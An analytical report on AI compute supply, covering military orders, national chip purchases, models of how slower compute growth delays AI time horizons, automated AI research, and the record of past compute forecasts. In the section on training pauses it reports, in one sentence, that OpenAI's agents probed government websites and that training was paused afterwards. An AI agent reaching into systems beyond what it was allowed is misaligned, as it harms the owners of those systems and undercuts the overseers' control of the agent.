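The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year under the Defense Production Act and doesn't routinely publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell how many have involved AI chips or memory. The best-known use of the Act in AI was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

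Military orders would have to be very large to affect the labs much. Nvidia probably sold about 2 million GPUs in its latest quarter, so a rated order for 100,000 would take four or five days of its output. For the 2026 financial year, the Defense Department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, much of it for drones and other vehicles. Four times that amount, spent entirely on Nvidia's data-centre products, would be about an eighth of Nvidia's sales at the latest annual rate.

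A smaller order could still hurt if it were for a scarce part. For example, so much memory is already under long-term contract that a buyer that lost a shipment from Micron might not replace it quickly. But defence ministries also buy many kinds of chips that frontier labs don't use, and those orders wouldn't directly displace accelerators.

A defence ministry can also limit a lab's access to customers. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use of Claude, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk to keep Claude out of defence contractors' military work. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so any business it lost was small compared with its growth. An order barring cloud companies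 from serving a lab that rents its compute would be far more damaging.

### National purchases

Several governments want AI computing capacity at home, either for their own researchers and agencies or to attract companies. The table compares some announced plans with the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents that all chip designers together would sell in 2026 if sales stay on trend. Each chip is counted as about 2.4 H100s, which is typical of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The figure for the UAE campus assumes the same compute per megawatt as Colossus 2.

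| Plan | Announced size | H100-equivalents | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE campus | 5 gigawatts | up to 5.9 million | 20% |
| European Union "gigafactories" | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | 1.2 million | 4% |
| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia GPUs | 0.6 million | 2% |
| India's national AI programme | About 38,000 GPUs | under 0.1 million | 0.3% |

In 2024 Japan's government promised more than ¥10 trillion, or about $65 billion, for AI and chips by its 2030 financial year. Spread over seven years, that is about $9 billion a year, or 1% of what UBS expects the world to spend on AI this year.

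These shares overstate what states will take from frontier labs. The chips in every plan except India's would arrive over several years, while chip output keeps growing. Most of South Korea's GPUs are for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai rather than the government, and some of those companies would have bought chips anyway. OpenAI was supposed to rent a fifth of the UAE campus, so part of that compute would have gone to a frontier lab.

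### How many months would a lab lose?

Suppose that states or armed forces diverted 20% of one year's new chips, and that every other buyer lost the same share. On the world's trend, the calculation goes like this:

1. A buyer starts the year with 1 unit of compute and expects to add 1.5, which would bring its total to 2.5.
2. It loses 20% of the additions, so it adds 1.2 and ends the year with 2.2.
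3. On trend, it would have reached 2.2 units after 10.3 months. It is therefore 1.7 months behind.

A frontier lab that normally quadruples its compute each year loses slightly less time, because it can make up a given shortfall faster:

| Share of one year's new chips diverted | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if it grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 1.4 months |
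| 50% | 4.7 months | 4.1 months |

If deliveries then returned to their original trend, the delay would shrink. A year later, the buyer on the 2.5-fold trend would be less than three weeks behind, because the missing chips would be a much smaller share of its stock. If diversion continued every year, the delay would grow.

Realistic national purchases would have much less effect than any case in the table. If a quarter of the capacity in the four national plans arrived in 2027, it would use less than 3% of that year's chips if supply stayed on trend, and delay other buyers by about six days. The delay would probably be shorter for the leading labs, which could outbid smaller customers for the remaining chips. A state would have to requisition chips on a wartime scale to cause a compute slowdown that could be distinguished from the normal variation between quarters.

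### States could keep the boom going

Governments could also keep compute growing if private investors stop paying for it. They can give grants, buy shares, guarantee loans or rent capacity. The United States has already done some of this for chipmakers. The CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised $52 billion in subsidies, and in 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

Subsidies for factories would be most useful after a crash because factories take so long to build. Wei said the schedule for TSMC's new investment in Arizona depends on the market, so a fall in demand could delay it. If a government paid TSMC to continue, the world would have more capacity when demand recovered. But this would be expensive, since TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 alone, more than the CHIPS Act's entire subsidy.

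Loan guarantees could support data centres more quickly. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, or about $180 billion a year at that rate. If private lenders refused to cover that gap, a government could guarantee the loans. It would pay only if borrowers defaulted. If a tenth of the money were lost, the guarantees would cost about $18 billion a year. Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system in 2008, so a government might be willing to spend $18 billion a year in a crisis.

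But OpenAI and the neoclouds would probably need help before the hyperscalers did. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for chip financing, then withdrew the suggestion after criticism. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. That promise would be harder to keep in a crash that threatened pensions, banks and the US lead over China.

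A rescue could also come too late. TSMC received its final CHIPS Act award more than two years after the law passed, and a data-centre developer without cash would go bankrupt in that time. Governments might want something in return, such as a share of the computing power. A rescued lab could then keep its data centres but have less compute for training its own models.

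## Models of how slower compute growth affects AI capabilities

A two-month delay in a lab's chip deliveries may not delay its next AI release by two months. To estimate the resulting delay, researchers need a measure of capability and a model of how capability depends on compute.

One such measure is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

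### From compute to time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that models improve because labs train them with more compute and find algorithms that use compute more efficiently. Finding those algorithms takes experiments, which also need compute.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y* | 50% time horizon, in minutes |
| *C* | Compute used to train the model |
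| *E* | Compute used for experiments |
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency: how far each unit of training compute goes |
| *F* | The unknown function that turns training into a time horizon |
| *λ* | How strongly extra experimental compute speeds up the search for better algorithms |
| *β* | How quickly better algorithms become harder to find |
| *γ* | Percentage rise in *Y* when *C* rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same |
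| *g* | Growth rate, as the natural logarithm of a year's growth (tripling is ln 3, or 1.10) |

The argument goes like this:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency: *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*). Doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute.
2. Efficiency improves at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. More experiments speed it up, but each gain makes the next one harder.
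3. Dividing by *A* shows that efficiency's growth rate is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. That ratio settles down only when the top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives *g*(*A*) = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*(*E*).
4. It follows from the first step that *g*(*Y*) = *γ* × [*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)]. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and *g*(*Y*) = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*(research compute).
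5. Time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so *γ* must have stayed roughly constant. If it remains constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in research compute.

The paper puts *γ* at 0.454 and takes a value of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* from earlier work. With these values, doubling training compute alone would lengthen the time horizon by 37%, and doubling both training and experimental compute would eventually lengthen it by 85%.

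Because the growth rates are logarithmic, half the growth of a quantity that triples every year is 1.7-fold growth, since two such years make a tripling. A fall from 3-fold to 1.5-fold growth is therefore a cut of more than half. Suppose that the time horizon had been doubling every four months:

1. The growth rate of compute falls from ln 3 (1.10) to ln 1.5 (0.41), or 37% of its old value.
2. The time horizon also grows at 37% of its old rate, so its doubling time rises to 4 ÷ 0.37, or about 11 months.
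3. Going from tasks that take two working days to tasks that take a working month, a tenfold increase, would take three years instead of 13 months.

The full slowdown wouldn't arrive at once, because labs could keep improving efficiency for a while with the experiments they can already run. The next table follows the same example through the transition, assuming that *λ* is 1, which means that doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of improvement.

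| Time since compute growth fell | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 months |
| One year | 8.0 months |
| Two years | 9.1 months |
| Long run | 10.8 months |

Training and releasing a model takes additional months, so the public would notice the change later still.

### How well the model fits

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant. They needed models that differed in training compute but not in algorithms, so they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, but measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

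If *γ* is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. The 30 data points came close to this pattern, with a single slope explaining 90.6% of the variation after allowing for different starting levels. The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raised the variation explained to 94.9%.

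This supports the link between training compute and time horizon over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It doesn't test whether efficiency depends on experimental compute, the assumption that makes the predicted slowdown so large. The steady growth of both trends can't be used to test this either, because labs also hired more researchers and collected more data in the same years. The paper estimates that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

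A four-month doubling time would be hard to explain with this model. The paper finds that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. A seven-month doubling time means about 3.3-fold growth a year, while a four-month doubling time would require research compute to grow eightfold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which would give a doubling time of six months. If the time horizon is doubling faster than that, something besides compute is contributing to the growth and might continue to do so in a bust.

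### The forecast and OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, as The Information reported them in September 2025, in their forecast. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If the simple trend continued, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the compute slowdown, it would reach that point in 2033. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on one-month tasks by seven years.

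Harder milestones are delayed longer because labs reach them later, when compute is already growing slowly. AI would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks only two years late. But that delay would grow to seven years if the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, because each further gain would take more compute than the last.

Newer projections of OpenAI's spending are higher, though they disagree:

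| Projection | Total through 2030 | Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $600bn | 1.45-fold | 1.9-fold | 8.7 months |
| OpenAI, reported in July | $750bn | 1.57-fold | 2.0-fold | 7.8 months |
| OpenAI, July presentation | $856bn | 1.64-fold | 2.1-fold | 7.3 months |
| Bernstein, November | $614bn | 1.46-fold | 1.9-fold | 8.6 months |

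The totals come, in order, from iTnews' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*, Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, Stan's (2026) *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, and 杨's (2026) *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The other columns are rough calculations that start from the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would spend on compute in 2026. They assume steady growth in spending, 30% more compute per dollar each year, and a four-month doubling time at OpenAI's recent fourfold growth.

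Every projection implies a large slowdown even if OpenAI carries out its plan in full. The $256 billion increase between February and the July presentation shortens the doubling time by less than a month and a half. Stan points out that part of that increase may come from a wider definition, because the July total includes infrastructure. Bernstein's total is lower because it counts only contracts OpenAI has disclosed, and it could fall further if builders deliver late or cancel projects.

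Research spending will probably change more sharply than steady growth suggests. According to second-hand figures in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, OpenAI expected to spend about $25 billion on research compute in 2026, $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less in 2030. These projections probably date from before July, since their 2030 revenue is lower than in the July presentation. Research spending would grow 2.2-fold a year until 2028 and then almost stop growing. If each dollar bought 30–49% more compute every year, research compute would go from roughly tripling each year to growing 1.3- to 1.5-fold. A four-month doubling time would become 12 to 16 months.

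OpenAI may also find it hard to pay for compute around 2028. In its July presentation, it expected revenue of $840 billion and total spending of $1.118 trillion from 2026 to 2030, a shortfall of $278 billion. The $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported that, in December, OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If the July total still holds, OpenAI would burn the other $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. The 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion, about twice OpenAI's annualised revenue in November.

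Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as a given, but labs buy it partly with revenue from customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback loop, in which better AI models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better models. In a downturn the loop could run in reverse, and capability growth would then slow by more than the initial spending cut implies.

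### Does efficiency depend on compute?

The answer changes the forecast more than any other assumption. In each row below, the doubling time starts at four months and growth in research compute falls from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

| What drives algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time in the long run |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 10.8 months |
| Compute and researchers, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 8.4 months |
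| Compute and researchers, with staff growing 2.5-fold a year | 7.3 months |
| Neither: efficiency keeps growing 2.8-fold a year | 5.9 months |

The first row uses the main model. The next two use the appendix version, which gives researchers about two thirds of the weight in finding better algorithms and compute one third. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that staff grow 1.6-fold a year, and concluded that including staff growth made little difference. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of two- to threefold growth at frontier labs. Growth that fast makes compute matter noticeably less. Labs would probably hire more slowly in a financial bust, which would move the result back towards the first row. A chip shortage or a government limit on data centres needn't affect hiring in the same way.

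Some efficiency gains need little compute. By 2026, training a model as good as GPT-2 took about 700 times less compute than in 2019, and experiments at that size cost very little. Programmers can also speed up existing code without training a new frontier model. But code that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can be made at most twice as fast.

Improving one part of training also helps less once the other parts use most of the compute. If two processes each take half of the compute and a lab cuts what one of them needs by a factor of ten, it still needs 55% of the original total, so overall efficiency improves only 1.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues expect such improvements to produce spurts of progress that fade unless labs also find ways to make the other parts more efficient.

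Other gains appear mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, has grown 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A lab whose training runs stopped growing would lose part of that difference. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, so researchers don't agree on how fast efficiency is growing or how much of that growth depends on compute.

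Distillation probably helps Chinese labs stay closer to American ones than their compute would suggest, but a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. It can distil its own largest model into a smaller one that needs less compute to run, which frees chips for research, but it has to train the large one first. In a compute slowdown, distillation would therefore narrow the gap between labs more than it would raise the best models' capabilities.

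### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

AI systems already do much of the work inside AI labs. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If AI could do the rest, a lab could add research labour without hiring anyone. Better AI would then find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI.

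Economists describe the possible limit on this process with a formula for two inputs:

Speed of progress = [0.5 × *K*^*ρ* + 0.5 × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *K* is compute, *L* is research labour by people or AI, and *ρ* describes how easily one can replace the other. Today's compute, labour and speed all equal 1. If *ρ* is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above 0.5^(1/*ρ*):

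| *ρ* | Highest possible speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Economists who study labour and physical capital in other industries usually find values between about −1.2 and −0.15. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that these values overstate the bottleneck for AI. The studies measure what happens when a factory adds workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. They also cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. Finally, researchers need compute in order to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips.

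A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that more efficient algorithms don't let labs run more of them. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's compute for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has already fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a strong argument against a strict bottleneck, but a weaker one is still possible. Leading labs gained both researchers and compute over that decade, and algorithms might have improved faster if near-frontier experiments had been cheaper.

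Forethought thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It puts the chance of a very fast software takeoff, in which effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, at 10–40%.

Making up for a compute slowdown would take much less than that. In the running example, efficiency would have to grow about 5.7-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, so algorithms would have to improve about 1.7 times as fast. Even if *ρ* were −0.4, roughly three times today's research labour would be enough at first, though the lab would need more to keep up the pace as ideas got harder to find.

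If *ρ* is negative, though, automation eventually makes compute more important. Once AI labour is very abundant, adding more hardly helps, and the speed of progress becomes proportional to compute. A chip shortage would then slow a lab that had automated all its research more than one that still relied on people.

Direct evidence on *ρ* is scarce and contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate implies that labour can easily replace compute, but a second estimate, which accounts for the need for experiments to grow with the largest models, implies the opposite. The dispute is therefore partly about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already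 extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but call the overall evidence mixed and ask labs for more data.

They also cite estimates that full automation would more than overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If those estimates held and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human researchers but explicitly leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it can't show what would happen in a bust.

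Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could already sustain accelerating progress if compute and staff stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, this would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%.

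The feedback therefore has about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain itself. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6% through better AI researchers, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At constant strength, the feedback magnifies growth in compute and staff but can't replace it. If both grew half as fast, capabilities would eventually improve half as fast too, so Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion would still hold with AI doing some of the research. The conclusion would fail if the feedback became strong enough to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the feedback has been strengthening.

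AI can't yet replace a lab's staff. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*). AI systems that do research also need chips. A lab short of compute would have to divide it between customers, experiments and these systems, and no lab publishes how much compute these systems use.

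### Compute that labs could take from other users

If the world's compute grew more slowly, the leading labs could keep increasing their own for a while by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20–30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The table gives Epoch's later figures for each large lab and its share of a world total of 12–16 million H100-equivalents.

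| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the world's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

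The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers running open models, and social media systems that choose posts and advertisements, among others.

Suppose that the three independent labs start with 25% of the world's compute and keep growing 2.5-fold a year, while yearly chip additions stay flat:

| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's compute | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
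| Compute the labs need | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.56 | 3.91 |
| Share of the world's compute | 25% | 39% | 71% | 140% |

The labs would run out of room to increase their share of the world's compute after about two and a half years, or in less than a year and a half if they tried to grow fourfold a year. Their share has probably risen since 2025. If they grew fourfold in 2026 while the world's compute grew 2.6-fold, their share is now about 38%, and they would run out of room in a little under two years at 2.5-fold annual growth. Google and Meta's labs also want more compute, which would shorten that time further.

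How much the buffer helps depends on what causes the slowdown. If a war or an export ban cut chip supply while investors kept funding the labs, the labs could outbid almost anyone else. In a financial bust, other users might give up chips cheaply, but OpenAI could struggle to pay even low rents. Long contracts also tie up much of the world's compute, and Google and Meta would have to sacrifice some of their cloud or advertising business to give their labs more compute.

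Anthropic has already taken over compute in this way. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal also included part of Colossus 2 and cost up to $15 billion a year. It helped Anthropic but only moved compute from one frontier lab to another.

Labs can also reassign their own chips. If OpenAI raised research's share of its compute from half to three quarters, its research compute would grow 1.5-fold, which is three or four months of growth at its recent pace, but compute for paying customers would halve. A lab could instead double the share of research compute it spends on final training runs, from a tenth to a fifth. On Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, that would gain about three months of normal progress. A lab can make either change only once or twice, so these changes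 would hide the start of a long slowdown but not prevent it.

### Training pauses

Labs also slowed some of their work on purpose in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after its agents probed government websites, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

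These pauses make it harder to tell whether a shortage of compute is slowing progress. Suppose a lab's time horizon normally doubles every four months, but a pause stops all progress for two of the next six months. The horizon doubles only once in that time, so its measured doubling time is six months. Someone who used Whitfill and colleagues' model and didn't know about the pause would conclude that growth in research compute had fallen from 3-fold to 2.1-fold a year.

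The actual effect of the 2026 pauses was probably smaller, because they covered only some kinds of training and researchers could use the chips for other work. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for outside testing by November. A paused lab also keeps its compute, so it can make up some of the lost work later, whereas a lab that can't get chips falls further behind each month. Chip rental prices help distinguish the two cases, because a shortage pushes them up, while a pause leaves the lab with spare capacity and no reason to pay more.

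## Forecasts of compute growth and their record

Researchers have predicted before that AI would run short of money and chips. In January 2022, two analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the growth of training compute could not last, and enough time has now passed to check their forecast.

### CSET's forecast of 2022

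Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, started from a trend that OpenAI had published in 2018. The compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They worked out what the next models on that trend would cost at Google's cloud prices:

| Date | Cost of training the largest model, on trend |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million |
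| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as America's National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, as much as a year of the Apollo programme at its share of GDP |
| June 2026 | More than American GDP |

Even if cheaper chips doubled compute per dollar every two years, the latest projected date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already. They expected growth to slow rather than stop, and more of AI's progress to come from better algorithms and specialised applications.

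They were right that compute would fall below the trend. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for 2020. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 2% of what the trend implied for the end of that year.

But growth slowed much less than Lohn and Musser's paper might have suggested. Training compute has grown 4–5-fold a year since 2010, and the cost of training frontier models about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025). Lohn and Musser doubted that anyone would soon spend as much on training a single model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. That still seems right, but their forecast was followed by the largest investment boom in the history of computing, in which the computers at Stargate Abilene alone cost an estimated $22–28 billion.

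*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* found that costs grew about 3.1-fold a year across all systems and 1.6-fold for the largest ones, then lowered its forecast partly because of Lohn and Musser's argument. Epoch AI's reported 2.5-fold growth is well above the paper's rate for the largest systems.

Their conclusion held up even though some of their inputs were very inaccurate. They estimated that 35 million accelerators a year were reaching data centres, and admitted that this was probably too high. Nvidia sold roughly 2 million GPUs in its latest quarter, after years of rapid growth. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year, a tenfold error in the supply of chips moves the breaking point by only about a year. The same error matters more in today's forecasts, because at 2.5-fold annual growth it moves the date by two and a half years.

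### A forecast that was too high

OpenAI's trend line, if extended, is also the best example of an overestimate. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. By the end of 2024, the line would have reached about 10²⁹ operations. The largest models trained that year used perhaps 3 × 10²⁶, so the line was too high by a factor of several hundred.

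It covered only six years and a handful of record-setting models, in a period when developers were starting from tiny budgets. Epoch AI, which uses more models and a longer period, says that extending its own trend from 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well. Epoch made this check in hindsight, but the result suggests that the choice of data mattered more than the decision to extrapolate.

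### Physical limits to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. It estimated how large a run each possible bottleneck would allow:

| Bottleneck | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites in several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
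| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought that was feasible, and concluded that power would probably be the first constraint and chips the second.

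So far the power estimate looks too low. Epoch AI's central figure was about 30 gigawatts for AI data centres in the United States by 2030. If the world now has around 44 gigawatts in service and the United States has 72% of it, the country has about 32 gigawatts and passed that figure in 2026. Epoch AI's forecast started from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and grew 47% a year, which gives less than 10 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Both the world total and the American share are rough, but the world total would have to be more than three times too high for the forecast to be on schedule.

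The study did not consider whether anyone would pay for this growth. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, does consider this and still expects 4–5-fold growth to continue, with the largest run reaching 10²⁹ operations. It argues that companies had already committed to the next generation of clusters, which would cover growth to 2028. It says the trend could change if investor sentiment or regulation shifts, if chips or energy run short, or if AI takes over much of AI research.

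One of its financial checks is already out of date. Nvidia's share price in 2025 implied that the company's revenue would grow to about $200 billion a year, but in the latest quarter revenue was running at more than twice that rate.

The upper end of the forecast is hard to reconcile with the rest of it, though. *AI in 2030* expects the installed stock of leading chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, and estimates that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of that stock. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fourfold a year for five years, one run would need 40% of the world's leading chips. If it grew fivefold a year, one run would need more than all of them. Runs could last longer, or chip production could grow faster than 2.3-fold a year, as it has since the forecast. Otherwise, growth in training compute would have to fall below the forecast before 2030, even if investors kept funding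 it.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, puts the limit at money. His *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes the following argument:

1. The computing speed of the largest training systems is on course to grow about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.
2. Compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of that growth comes from spending more.
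3. On trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which is barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which isn't unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.
4. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as compute per dollar. The 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

His forecast for 2026 was accurate. He expected 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene, and Epoch AI's count of about a million H100-equivalents is consistent with the lower figure.

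A reply to the post estimates that compute would keep growing about 1.56-fold a year, because chip factories would continue to expand and Nvidia would have to accept lower margins. Nesov answers that removing those margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three, and would help only once. Another reply predicts that if compute slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

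Nesov also expects natural text to run out at about the same time. He estimates that a model trained on the 2028 system could make use of 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, because models can generate some of their own training data, especially in fields such as programming where a computer can check the answers. If that works less well in other fields, growth in capabilities could slow before growth in compute does.

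The $140 billion system now looks easier to finance than it did in 2025. It would take about 9% of the AI capex that UBS expects in 2028, while the $770 billion system would take more than half.

### Bank forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Banks forecast spending rather than compute, and they have a financial interest in the boom. Goldman Sachs, for instance, is helping to sell SpaceX's debt, and UBS labels some of its AI research as marketing. The figures below come, in order, from Al Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), TMTPost's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (2026), Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027* and Eastmoney's *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天 云厂商明年资本开支达1.75万亿美元* (2026).

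| Forecast | What it counts | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | Capex of five hyperscalers | $1.2tn | – |
| Morgan Stanley, July 2026 | Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX | $1.2tn | $1.4tn |
| UBS, November 2026 | AI capex worldwide | $1.4tn | $1.5tn |
| UBS's chief economist, November 2026 | Hyperscalers' capex | $1.75tn | – |

UBS expects $1 trillion of AI capex in 2026, so its forecast implies growth of 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028. Its report recommends staying invested in AI even though it forecasts this sharp slowdown in spending. The next table converts the spending forecast into compute, assuming that each dollar buys 30–49% more compute every year and that the stock of compute starts on the 2.5-fold trend.

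| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 40% | 7% |
| Growth in yearly additions of compute | 1.8–2.1-fold | 1.4–1.6-fold |
| Growth in the world's stock of compute | 2.1–2.3-fold | 1.7–1.9-fold |

Even without a crash, a war or a new law, the world would be five to seven months behind the trend at the end of 2028. The gap would keep growing if spending stayed flat afterwards.

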